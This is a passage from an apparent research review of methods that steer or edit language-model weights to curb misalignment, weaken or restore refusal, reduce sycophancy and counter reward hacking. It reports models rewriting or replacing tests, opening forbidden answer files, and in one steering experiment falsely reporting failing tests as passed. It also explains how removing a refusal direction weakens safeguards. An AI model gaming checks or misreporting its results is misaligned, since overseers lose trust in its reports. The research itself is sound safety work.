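Drake and Eberstadt built a persona vector in the original Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and compared it with the direction from their insecure-code fine-tune. Adding the persona vector to the original model raised misaligned answers to 11.5%, while adding the fine-tune's direction at the same strength produced none in 800 answers. But in the medical fine-tune, removing that model's own direction reduced misaligned answers to 10%, while removing the persona vector left them at 27%. A vector that can install a behavior is therefore not necessarily the one to remove when fine-tuning has installed it.

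Persona vectors can also suppress traits. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples of undesirable traits raised their frequency from 4–34% to 89–100%. Steering the original models away from the traits as they generated answers reduced the frequency to below 6%. The answers stayed coherent except in one case, hallucination in a Llama model, where coherence fell to 40%. These results do not show that steering can undo the fine-tuning, because the steered models had not been fine-tuned on the traits.

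The same study also tested preventative steering, which adds the persona vector while the model trains on the harmful examples. This reduces the pressure on the weights to move in that direction. It kept answers coherent but only partly suppressed the traits. The vectors also affected refusal, which made the models safer in most runs, except with a sycophancy vector in Llama.

The sign of the steering matters, because steering away from misalignment during training, the intuitive choice, can make a model more misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt steered away from the misalignment direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter one. Random directions of the same size did not raise the rate. Training probably compensated for the steering by pushing the weights further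 toward misalignment, and nothing opposed this push once the steering stopped.

Traits also differ in how easily steering can change them. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) finds that the standard method could not extract a usable direction for some traits, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model could still work. It concludes that traits are poorly described as sliders.

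Further fine-tuning can also suppress a harmful persona. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After about 120 examples, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%.

Such quick recoveries can be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a single rank-one adapter on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, alternating between risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it then stayed aligned through another round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers used answers of similar length, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. The OpenAI experiments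 used different data, so they may not have this problem.

Rao and colleagues also checked whether they could tell from the adapter's weights when the behavior changed. In the first round of risky training, the adapter's vectors changed direction sharply at around step 200, similar to a turn that earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment. The later rounds showed no such turn, so anyone watching only for it would have missed the later changes in behavior.

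## Small edits to refusal

Small edits can strengthen refusal, or restore it after fine-tuning has weakened it. One method adds a single direction to a model's weights, using 50 pairs of prompts and no training. Another restores refusal in a fine-tuned model with one training example. "Small" can therefore describe either the change to the weights or the amount of data used. Any edit that makes a model refuse more can also cause over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests.

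### From one direction to several

Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls refusal in many open chat models. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, recounts that adding this direction makes a model refuse even harmless requests. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched the weights of two Llama 2 chat models for parts that mattered for safe answers but not for general tasks. These parts made up about 3% of the weights, or 2.5% of the ranks. Removing either the direction or these parts greatly weakened refusal but left most other abilities intact.

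Refusal depends on more of the model than the 3% figure includes, because the method left out many of the parts that mattered most for safe answers but also mattered for general tasks. Even 3% of a 7-billion-parameter model is about 200 million weights. Wei and colleagues also found that deleting the weights least important for safe answers made the model slightly more resistant to one kind of attack.

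Later studies found more than one direction related to refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal, and found that a jailbroken model can comply with a request while still representing it as harmful. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified several directions that each influence refusal, and intervening on one barely affects the others. Directions found later in the search had weaker effects, perhaps because the search became harder or because a model has only a few such directions.

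Small models also vary, with one direction accounting for most refusals in Qwen-1.8B-Chat but far fewer in the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. In the 1-billion-parameter version, four directions from neighboring layers have more effect together than any one of them has alone.

### Why over-refusal rises too

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks a model cannot do. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had a similar effect on how often the model refused. They differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. The direction for incomplete questions produced brief expressions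 of confusion, while others produced moral objections or legal warnings.

One study tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 prompts that a model should refuse and 100 that it should answer. The prompts were chosen so that each model initially handled half of each group correctly. Adding a refusal direction usually raised the refusal rate above 90% in both groups. Across all 33 combinations of model and direction, accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%.

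Adding the same amount to every request's internal score does not change the order of the scores, so it cannot help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 10. Two harmful requests score 12 and 8, and two harmless ones score 9 and 1. Adding 3 to every score makes the model refuse the second harmful request, but also the harmless one that scored 9.

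The drawback is larger when more harmless requests lie near the refusal threshold. Joad and colleagues' test set contained many, since the unmodified models already refused half of the harmless prompts. Everyday use probably includes fewer of them.

### Writing refusal into the weights

Rank-one safety injection (ROSI) makes a push toward refusal permanent. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, average a model's activations over 50 harmful prompts and subtract the average over 50 harmless ones. They scale the result to length one, which gives the direction ŝ, and change every matrix W that writes into the residual stream to

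W′ = W + αŝw̄ᵀ,

where w̄ is the average of the rows of W and α sets the strength.

This update has the same form as a rank-one adapter, with w̄ as the input direction and ŝ as the output direction, but it requires no training. For an input x, it adds α(w̄·x)ŝ to the output. Because w̄ is the average row of W, w̄·x is the average of the numbers in Wx. When that average is negative, ROSI pushes away from refusal instead of toward it. For example, if W has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), the input (1, 1) gives the output (3, 1), so ROSI adds 2αŝ. The input (−1, 1) gives (−3, 1), whose average is −1, so ROSI adds −αŝ.

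ROSI raised refusal of harmful requests in all nine chat models that Abu Shairah and colleagues tested. The table shows percentages for five of them before and after the edit, on 550 direct harmful questions, 512 ordinary instructions and the WildJailbreak set of jailbreak prompts.

| Model | Harmful questions refused | Ordinary instructions answered | Jailbreaks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
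| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4 → 99.3 | 98.6 → 91.4 | 91.8 → 58.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79.5 → 92.7 | 99.2 → 95.9 | 18.7 → 7.5 |
| Yi-6B | 81.3 → 99.5 | 99.6 → 97.7 | 89.4 → 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 99.0 | 90.7 → 36.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 → 99.1 | 99.6 → 99.6 | 14.8 → 1.8 |

The Llama-3.2-1B result shows that an edit can strengthen a behavior without capturing all of it, because one direction accounts for only a small part of the model's refusals.

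Abu Shairah and colleagues point out that the smallest models gained more in refusing harmful requests than they lost in answering ordinary ones. This comparison is misleading because most requests are harmless. If 100 of every 10,000 requests were harmful, then by the table's figures ROSI would make Qwen2.5-0.5B refuse 9 more harmful requests and about 710 more harmless ones. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in the table lose one point or less, but ordinary instructions are an easy test because few lie near the threshold.

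General abilities barely changed. Scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, moved by at most 0.6 points. The largest loss on any benchmark was 4.4 points on a set of yes/no questions, again in the smallest model.

ROSI also increased refusal in the Dolphin models, whose developers had fine-tuned them to ignore safety. These models refuse too rarely to yield a useful direction by themselves, so the researchers computed the direction while a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) told the model to reject harmful requests. They then tested the edited model without that prompt. Refusal of direct harmful questions rose from 65.8% to 100% in an 8-billion-parameter version and from 23.5% to 46.0% in a 1-billion-parameter version. When the researchers computed the direction without the system prompt, the edit reduced refusal in three of the four models.

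Refusing direct questions did not make these models resistant to jailbreaks. Even the 8-billion-parameter version, which refused every direct question after the edit, complied with 83% of the WildJailbreak prompts.

### Repair from a single example

*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned aligned models on harmful answers, ordinary tasks or a mixture of the two. It then repaired them with ten training passes over a single example, a question about bypassing security checks followed by a two-sentence refusal. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with.

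| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

The repair worked about as well after fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples. When the fine-tuning had also taught a useful task, such as writing database queries or solving math problems, the repair lowered the score on that task by at most 0.3 points. The repair also worked on GPT-4.1, using ten examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least that many.

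The repaired models refused more than the originals did, and their wording changed. In a sample exchange about explosives, the original Llama model explained the legal and physical dangers, while the repaired one gave a short refusal ending "Please follow safety guidelines." The training example ended with almost the same words. The model may have learned a stock reply to harmful requests instead of regaining its old behavior.

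Zhang and colleagues used only one example to repair the model, but they selected it from 256 candidates with an algorithm that compares the repaired model with both the original and the fine-tuned one. This selection explains only part of the effect. In Llama-2-7B, where harmful fine-tuning had raised compliance to 95.2%, three general refusals reduced it to between 0% and 0.3%. Refusals about specific topics, such as malware or financial advice, reduced it to between 0.6% and 16.4%.

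They attribute the quick recovery to the low rank of the safety gradient, the change in the weights that would most quickly make the refusal more probable. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 20 singular directions held 92% of the gradient's energy. However, any short text produces a low-rank gradient. For a single weight matrix, the gradient is

G = δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + … + δ_T x_Tᵀ,

where xₜ is the matrix's input at token t, δₜ describes how the loss responds to the matrix's output there, and T is the number of tokens. Each term has rank one, so a 40-token exchange gives a gradient of rank at most 40, whether it contains a refusal or a recipe. To show that safety is special, one would have to compare refusals with harmless answers of the same length.

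The similarity between different refusals is better evidence. The gradient from one general refusal overlapped by 75% to 94% with the average gradient over all the candidates, which suggests that different refusals push the weights in similar directions. This also needs a comparison with harmless answers, since gradients from texts in the same format might overlap a lot anyway.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea more directly by changing the weights only along the gradient's strongest directions. This restored refusal with 20 directions according to their main analysis, or 50 according to their appendix. When they scaled the change below 0.8 times its standard strength, the model still complied with many harmful requests. Above 1.2 times, it refused so many harmless ones that its performance on the database task fell quickly.

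A simpler explanation for the recovery is that harmful fine-tuning leaves the ability to refuse mostly in place. The Dolphin models, for instance, could still refuse when instructed to in a system prompt. Training on one example may then be enough to make refusal the default again, just as adjusting 13 numbers can make a model use a way of solving math problems that it already has.

### Refusal training with LoRA

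A model can also learn stronger refusal through an ordinary low-rank adapter. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters, with a default rank of 8, on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers. The table compares this with training all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | MMLU | Competition math |
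|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| All weights, safety data | 0.05% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| All weights, safety and general data | 15.3% | 63.4% | 42.0% |
| LoRA, safety data | 0.45% | 53.5% | 45.6% |

LoRA prevented almost as many jailbreaks as training all the weights on the same data, with little loss of ability. Guessing among MMLU's four options would give 25%, and a model that had merely lost knowledge should not score below that, so the model that scored 9.3% was probably failing to answer at all. Mou and colleagues also read its answers and saw that such models often refused harmless instructions. The LoRA model's near-normal MMLU score rules out refusal on this scale, but not refusal of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

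The result depends on more than low rank. With LoRA trained on pairs of better and worse answers instead, 11% of jailbreaks still succeeded. Adapters trained on code or finance reduced general performance more than the safety adapter did.

Mou and colleagues argue that LoRA does little damage to a model's existing abilities because it puts safety in a subspace nearly orthogonal to them. They compared the top eight input singular directions of each update with the top eight of the original matrix, and reported the matrices where the two sets were most similar. The highest cosine similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

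However, most pairs of directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. If the update's directions were random, the highest similarity across the 224 matrices of Llama-3.1-8B would be about 0.06. The low figure for LoRA is therefore close to chance, and it is the high figure for full fine-tuning that needs explaining. The test also covers only the eight strongest directions of the original matrix. A full-rank square matrix responds to every input direction, so no update can be orthogonal to all of them. Researchers still disagree about whether safety has its own subspace.

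The activations give more direct evidence of low interference. LoRA shifted them less than full fine-tuning did on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks. A constant push toward refusal lacks this selectivity.

### Filtering a safety vector

*LSSF* (low-rank safety subspace fusion; Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) restores refusal by adding a stored update to a fine-tuned model. The method first uses 500 harmful examples to make a less safe copy of an aligned model, then subtracts the copy's weights from the aligned model's to get a safety vector δ. Adding δ to another fine-tuned version of the aligned model can restore refusal, but δ also contains changes that reduce other abilities.

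LSSF therefore filters δ before adding it. For each weight matrix, it collects the aligned model's outputs on 128 harmful requests with safe answers and finds their strongest directions with SVD. If the columns of U are the directions it keeps, the basic form of the repair is

W′ = W + αUUᵀδ,

where δ is now the part of the safety vector for that matrix. Multiplying by UUᵀ removes everything in δ that would write outside the kept directions. The full method also gives the strongest directions extra weight.

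Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to sort questions by topic reduced its refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, to 4%. LSSF raised the refusal rate to 100%, and accuracy on the sorting task was 64%, compared with 63% before. RESTA, an earlier method that adds a safety vector without LSSF's filter, raised the refusal rate to only 33% and reduced accuracy to 25%.

A second experiment tested the filter on a model that was already safe. Further training of Llama-3.1-8B on jailbreak data raised AdvBench refusal from 87% to 98%, but lowered its instruction-following score from 82% to 35%. Adding only the filtered part of that update to the original model also raised refusal to 98%, and kept the instruction-following score at 82%. This comparison suggests that much of the drop in instruction following after safety training comes from changes that aren't needed for refusal, though Zhou and colleagues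 did not measure over-refusal.

The filter is "low-rank" in a loose sense. LSSF keeps enough directions to reach a chosen share of the total entropy, where a direction with a share p of the energy contributes −p log p. This gives weak directions a lot of influence. Suppose one direction holds 90% of the energy and 100 others hold 0.1% each. The strong direction contributes only 12% of the entropy, so keeping 90% of the entropy requires 90 of the 101 directions. In Zhou and colleagues' tests at normal strength, refusal approached 100% only when the filter kept more than 80% of the entropy.

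### Which quantities are small

The four methods differ in how much data they use and in the rank of the change they make to each matrix.

| Study | Data | Rank of the change to each matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Shairah and colleagues | 50 pairs of prompts | 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 example, chosen from 256 | Not fixed; 20 or 50 in the restricted test |
| Mou and colleagues | 4,000 examples | 8 by default |
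| Zhou and colleagues | 500 examples for the vector, 128 for the filter | Different for each matrix |

Each of these edits changes matrices throughout the model. ROSI has the lowest rank, but in Llama-3.1-8B it changes at least 2.4 billion individual weights. Anyone with the original model can still reproduce the edit from one direction of 4,096 numbers and the strength α, whereas a rank-8 LoRA on all the attention and MLP matrices of the same model would have about 21 million trained numbers.

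A low-rank change can also be large. In most layers, the LoRA updates had a larger sum of squared entries than the full fine-tuning updates. Mou and colleagues tried LoRA ranks of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. The updates used all the available rank each time, and the choice of rank only slightly affected the results. We can't infer the dimension of refusal from the rank of these updates, because the researchers chose that rank in advance.

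A stronger edit can partly make up for lower rank. When LSSF kept only 50% of the entropy, multiplying the weight on the strongest direction by more than 2.5, with smaller increases for the others, restored nearly full refusal. Strength also affects over-refusal, which appeared in the one-shot experiments when the researchers made the same low-rank change about 20% stronger than normal. Comparing edits by rank alone is therefore not enough. A fairer test would adjust each edit until the models complied with equally few harmful requests, and count how often they refused harmless requests that sound dangerous. None of the four repair studies reports such a test.

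## Sycophancy and reward hacking: restricted training and tests of single directions

Training only a small part of a model, or using a single direction in its activations, can also reduce sycophancy and reward hacking. But an arbitrary part or direction might work just as well, so success doesn't prove that the chosen one represents the behavior. In one experiment, a direction that distinguishes vampires from werewolves prevented reward hacking as effectively as one built from examples of hacking.

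### Training 3% of the neurons

In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B by training only the neurons that best predict it. They collected sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers and used a sparse autoencoder to break the MLP's input into features at 9 layers of the smaller model and 11 of the larger. They then trained a linear probe, which gives each feature a weight, to tell the two kinds of answers apart.

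The autoencoder's decoder converts these weights on features into weights on the individual numbers in the MLP's input vector. O'Brien and colleagues call these numbers neurons, although the word more often refers to units inside the MLP. They ranked the neurons across all the chosen layers and kept the top ones that together held 20% of the total weight. These made up 3.2% of the neurons in the smaller model and 2.8% in the larger.

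During fine-tuning, a mask set the gradient to zero for all weights except those attached to the selected neurons. Each neuron's attached weights are one column in each of the MLP's two input matrices and one row in its output matrix. The training examples paired prompts containing a user's false belief with non-sycophantic answers, and a KL penalty kept the model's predictions close to those of the original model.

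Three percent of the neurons still contain many parameters. Each selected neuron in Gemma-2-2B has 3 × 9,216 = 27,648 weights, so the roughly 660 selected neurons have about 18 million. The total for Gemma-2-9B is about 47 million, while a rank-one LoRA on the similar-sized Llama-3-8B trains about three million. The rank of the update is more limited, because changing only k columns or k rows of a matrix gives an update of rank at most k. On average, k is about 74 per layer in the smaller model and 100 in the larger.

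The table shows how often, in percent, each model preferred the sycophantic answer to a neutral one on questions about natural language processing (NLP), politics and philosophy. The last row for each model uses neurons chosen by a probe on the raw activations, without the autoencoder.

| Model | Trained neurons | NLP | Politics | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 91.3 | 50.2 | 90.4 |
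| | Chosen with autoencoder | 50.0 | 79.6 | 50.2 |
| | Chosen without autoencoder | 50.3 | 86.4 | 54.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 98.6 | 74.2 | 98.7 |
| | Chosen with autoencoder | 83.4 | 86.1 | 60.8 |
| | Chosen without autoencoder | 79.9 | 92.2 | 69.6 |

Sycophancy rose on politics in both models in O'Brien and colleagues' own figures, although they write that it fell on all three sets. The drops to 50% are also ambiguous, because a model would score about 50% whether it ignored the user's opinion or ignored the question and guessed. The evaluation covers only sycophancy, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that training so few neurons can easily make a model forget other abilities.

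Results on the fourth benchmark, Syco-Bench, were mixed. Both models shifted their positions less to match the user's (scores fell from 4.39 to 2.68 and from 4.25 to 1.80), but they also accepted delusional statements more readily.

The selected neurons are probably not special. The two probes gave high weights to very different neurons, yet training either set had similar effects. O'Brien and colleagues do not report training a random 3% of neurons, which would be the obvious control. If that also worked, the result would resemble the mathematical experiments with random subspaces, where many different small sets of parameters were enough.

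### Penalizing reliance on a sycophancy direction

A single direction can also guide training without limiting which weights change. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies a training stage in which the open model OLMo 3 7B learns from pairs of better and worse answers and becomes more sycophantic. The paper measures sycophancy by how often the model changes its answer to a factual question after the user objects. A language model acting as judge flagged fewer than 1% of the training pairs as sycophantic.

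The sycophancy may come from the difference between the answers in each pair. The better answers mostly come from a 32-billion-parameter model and the worse ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and the larger model is over ten times as sycophantic. The trained model could learn this difference even if no single answer shows it.

Fel and colleagues computed a sycophancy direction v from the model's activations before this stage. They then added a penalty to the training loss,

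λ · E[ν(z, v)²],

where z is an activation and ν estimates how much its component along v contributes to the model's preference for the better answer. The model may still represent sycophancy, but it pays a cost for basing its preference on it.

With this penalty, the model kept nearly all the benchmark gains of ordinary training, while its sycophancy stayed near its earlier level. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Removing the 30,000 most suspicious pairs from the data did little better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces both sycophancy and the benchmark gains.

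The direction was not very useful for finding examples of the behavior in the training data. The text that activated it most strongly looked much like the text that activated random directions, and automatic descriptions were mostly about formatting and sentence boundaries. A direction can therefore be useful for changing a behavior even if it is not useful for finding examples of it.

Training also slightly shifted the model's representation of sycophancy. The original direction's AUC, which is the probability that a random sycophantic example scores higher than a random non-sycophantic one, fell from 0.98 to 0.93 (chance is 0.5). A newly fitted probe still separated the two kinds of example perfectly, so the penalty had not erased the concept.

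### How weight updates turn during reward hacking

Reward hacking often emerges partway through reinforcement learning, so researchers can compare weight updates from before and after it starts. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which they trained on math problems with a loophole in the prompt. At each checkpoint, they computed the strongest output singular direction of every weight matrix's update. They measured the cosine similarity between the directions at steps 20 and 80.

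In a run without hacking, the average similarity was about 0.8 for nearly every type of matrix. In a run with hacking it was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1. Comparing the five strongest directions gave the same pattern.

The extra turning may not be specific to hacking. With ordinary training, the model was exploiting the loophole almost fully within about 50 steps, so its behavior changed between the two checkpoints. Learning any new skill at that point might turn the update just as much. A run that learned a harmless skill would be a useful control. Rao and colleagues also found, with financial advice, that a model's behavior can change again without another sharp turn in its adapter.

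Deng and colleagues then used the directions to restrict training. They first ran a few steps of supervised training on clean data and kept the K strongest output directions of the resulting update as the columns of U. During reinforcement learning, they replaced each gradient G with

G′ = UΛUᵀG,

where Λ is a diagonal matrix that gives stronger directions more weight. For example, suppose that K is 1, the trusted direction is (1, 0), and G has rows (2, 1) and (3, 4). Then G′ has rows (2, 1) and (0, 0). The matrix can still learn to respond to any input, but only by writing along the trusted direction.

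The next table shows the true reward, which Deng and colleagues measured without the loophole. SAM is an existing method that favors solutions robust to small changes in the weights.

| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.000 |
| Projection onto 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
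| Projection onto 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection onto 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Projection delays hacking but doesn't rule it out. With five or ten directions, the model began hacking at about step 200. Based on the paper's batch sizes, two passes through the data probably take about 190 steps, so the table ends just before hacking begins in these runs. With one direction, the model did not reach full hacking within 400 steps.

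It is also unclear whether the clean directions matter. Restricting a matrix to writing along ten of about two thousand directions could slow the learning of any new behavior, including the loophole. Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary and do not report a comparison with ten random directions.

### Directions for shortcuts, deception and evaluation awareness

*From Rebound to Remedy* looked for reward hacking in the activations of Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It trained both models on programming problems and let them rewrite the function that tests their answers. For each of three concepts, it computed a direction from 60 pairs of sentences about topics other than coding. One pair for the shortcut concept contrasts closing support tickets without fixing anything, because the metric rewards closures, with fixing the underlying problem.

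The shortcut direction followed hacking most closely. Its average score rose with the hacking rate in both models, and it separated hacking answers from others with an AUC of 0.97. Control directions for verbosity, formality and code style had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.57. The deception score rose modestly, and the evaluation-awareness score rose moderately in Phi but stayed mostly flat in Llama.

*From Rebound to Remedy* suggests that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking rather than deliberate deception. The choice of sentences could also explain this result, since several of the shortcut sentences describe gaming a metric, which is nearly a definition of reward hacking, while the deception sentences concern hidden agendas and false appearances.

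The study then used the shortcut direction to change the rewards. If z is how far an answer's score lies above the group average, in standard deviations, the more successful version replaces the reward r of above-average answers with

r′ = r(1 − α·s(z)),

where s is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at z = 0 toward 1. Without this change, Phi rewrote the tests 99.9% of the time. With α = 1 the rate was still 84.0%, but with α = 2 it fell to 24.9%.

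The formula explains the sudden drop. With α = 1, a successful hack keeps up to half its reward, so it can still receive more reward than an honest failure. With α = 2, the multiplier is negative for every answer with an above-average shortcut score, so a successful hack loses reward, as does any honest solution with such a score.

A language model that read the answers and penalized apparent hacks reduced Phi's rate to 31.6%, which is not much worse. As described, the method scores each answer from the last token of the prompt. All answers to the same problem share that token, so their scores would be identical. Either the description is wrong or the method compares answers to different problems.

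### The vampire control

In 2026, Clark, who developed *AntiPaSTO*, tested whether a hacking direction could keep hacking out of a model altogether. The plan was to train Qwen3-4B with two LoRA adapters and use the direction to sort its answers. Answers that looked like hacks would train only one adapter, which would be deleted before deployment to remove what it had learned.

In the first results, the model hacked 32.3% of the time without sorting, on programming problems it had not trained on. Using the hacking direction reduced the rate to zero, but so did using a direction for vampires versus werewolves, and a random direction reduced it to 9.4%.

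To save time, Clark had added about four hacking answers from another source to each batch of 32 during the first 30 steps. All the honest answers came from the model. The directions therefore only had to separate the model's own writing from the other source's, and almost any meaningful direction could do that. Using only a random direction as the control would have been misleading, because it would have made the hacking direction look special.

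Clark then removed this flaw and tested the directions as classifiers of the model's own answers. The score combines precision P, the share of flagged answers that are hacks, with recall R, the share of hacks that the direction flags:

F = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R).

This score weights precision more heavily than recall. With P = 0.8 and R = 0.4, the score is 0.67, but swapping the two values gives 0.44. The columns below differ in the examples used to build the direction.

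| Where the direction was applied | True labels | Model-written hacks | Hand-written hacks | Vampires and werewolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Weight gradients | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Inside the adapter | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Adapter output | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

The best direction built without true labels scored 0.45, and one fitted to the true labels reached only 0.69, so a single direction did not separate hacks from honest answers well in this setting. In the weight gradients, a direction based on vampires and werewolves scored higher than one based on hand-written hacks. The scores also seem noisy, since the direction fitted to the true labels scored lower at the adapter's output than the one based on model-written hacks.

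Clark then skipped the sorting. Before training, he pointed one adapter toward the hacking direction and the other away from it, hoping that each would absorb the matching behavior. After training, the model hacked 52.9% of the time with both adapters and 19.5% after he removed the hacking adapter. However, when he reversed the two starting directions, the rate after removal was still about 22%, and the model solved slightly fewer problems. Most of the reduction may therefore come from deleting half of what the model had learned, regardless of which half.

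### Steering finished models

Steering experiments on larger models include better controls. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (*Breaking Bad*, 2026) built a direction from stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, going badly or well. The stories contained no examples of hacking. They then gave Qwen3.6-27B a coding task whose tests contradicted each other, so the model could pass only by cheating. The table shows how often it cheated when they subtracted different directions at the same strength.

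| Direction subtracted | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Random | Unchanged |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task impossibility | 80% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task going badly | 39% |

Nostalgia is the control direction here, as vampires were earlier. Its 14-point effect suggests that steering with any emotional direction produces part of the reduction, but the task direction has a much larger effect.

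Doubling the strength eliminated cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the model reported that the failing tests had passed. A low hacking rate can therefore mean that the model no longer detects its failures. The solve rate couldn't reveal this problem because this task was impossible.

The effect also varied between models and tasks. Subtracting the direction lowered Gemma-4-31B's hacking rate from 42% to 20% on impossible coding tasks. It made no difference on a business task whose instructions were unclear about whether copying a competitor's work was allowed.

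Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, built directions from transcripts of actual hacking by Qwen3.5-27B. They found that the directions for hacking and for explicitly declining to hack had a cosine similarity of 0.35, perhaps because the model writes both kinds of text when it is about to act. A direction that contrasts hacking with all other text would partly detect that the model is about to act, so they contrasted hacking with declining instead.

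They also steered only when necessary. If p is an activation's component along the hacking direction v, their method changes the activation h to

h − max(0, p − τ)v,

so nothing happens until p exceeds the threshold τ. This reduced hacking on corrupted coding problems from 27% to 3% or less, with little change in how many uncorrupted problems the model solved. A constant push along a vector trained for the purpose reduced it to zero. Simply adding written principles against hacking to the prompt reduced it to 2%, so the weights and activations were not the only effective place to intervene.

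### Why reward hacking may be less uniform than refusal

In every refusal, however it is worded, the model declines a request, but reward hacks have no common action. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides them into two overlapping groups, those that exploit a flawed reward and those that exploit gaps in the environment, such as bugs. Even within coding, a model might rewrite the tests, call a function it should not use, or return an object that compares as equal to any value.

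*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) gave 17 models the same 38 tasks and found that the task explained much more of the variation in hacking than the model did. The models hacked in 30.5% of runs on tasks that resembled general research pipelines, but in 2.9% of runs on more specialized tasks. *HARVE* (2026), which edits the reward models that grade answers, estimates a separate direction for each type of hack instead of looking for a common one.

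A disposition to cheat also differs from the skill of cheating. From the first training steps, the models in *From Rebound to Remedy* tried to cheat by rewriting the tests, but the new tests still checked the answers, and the models' own code failed them. The models went back to solving problems honestly for a while, then learned to replace the checks with print statements, which always pass.

The skill can also remain when the behavior disappears. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models with a flawed set of tests. The models became better at predicting what the tests would accept and at reasoning about loopholes before they began to hack regularly. When the researchers closed some loopholes, the models moved to others. Rewarding only correct solutions suppressed hacking, but the models could still explain the exploits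 when asked, and they quickly began hacking again when the flawed tests were restored.

Some evidence points to a shared disposition that one direction can affect. Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on number puzzles whose answers were in a file it was instructed not to open. Ordinary training raised the rate of opening the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and penalizing a random direction made no difference. Penalizing a hacking direction nearly stopped the model from opening the file. The models trained with the hacking-direction penalty were also tested on chess puzzles with a similar forbidden file, which they had not trained on. They opened that file at most 0.4% of the time, compared with 30% before any training.

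The puzzles and the chess task share the same exploit, so this transfer doesn't show that the direction covers other kinds of hacking. Meek and colleagues tested transfer more broadly and found that their directions from coding also reduced hacking on written tasks without code, although they had to choose new thresholds using 91 examples from those tasks and retrain some of the vectors. Steering toward the coding direction also made characters in the model's short stories lie more often. Given these effects, the direction probably captures something more general than cheating on coding tests.

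## Taking finished updates apart with singular value decomposition

Researchers can also train without any spectral restriction and then use SVD to split the finished update into components. They remove or rescale some of the components and test how the model's behavior changes. Which components carry an unwanted behavior depends on what else the model learned in the same training. In one set of models the strongest component seems to carry it, and in another the weakest components do.

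### Decomposing the change instead of the weights

The method subtracts the original matrix W from the fine-tuned one and decomposes the difference:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The singular values and directions here belong to ΔW, whereas SVF uses those of W. Keeping the k strongest components gives the matrix

W + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ.

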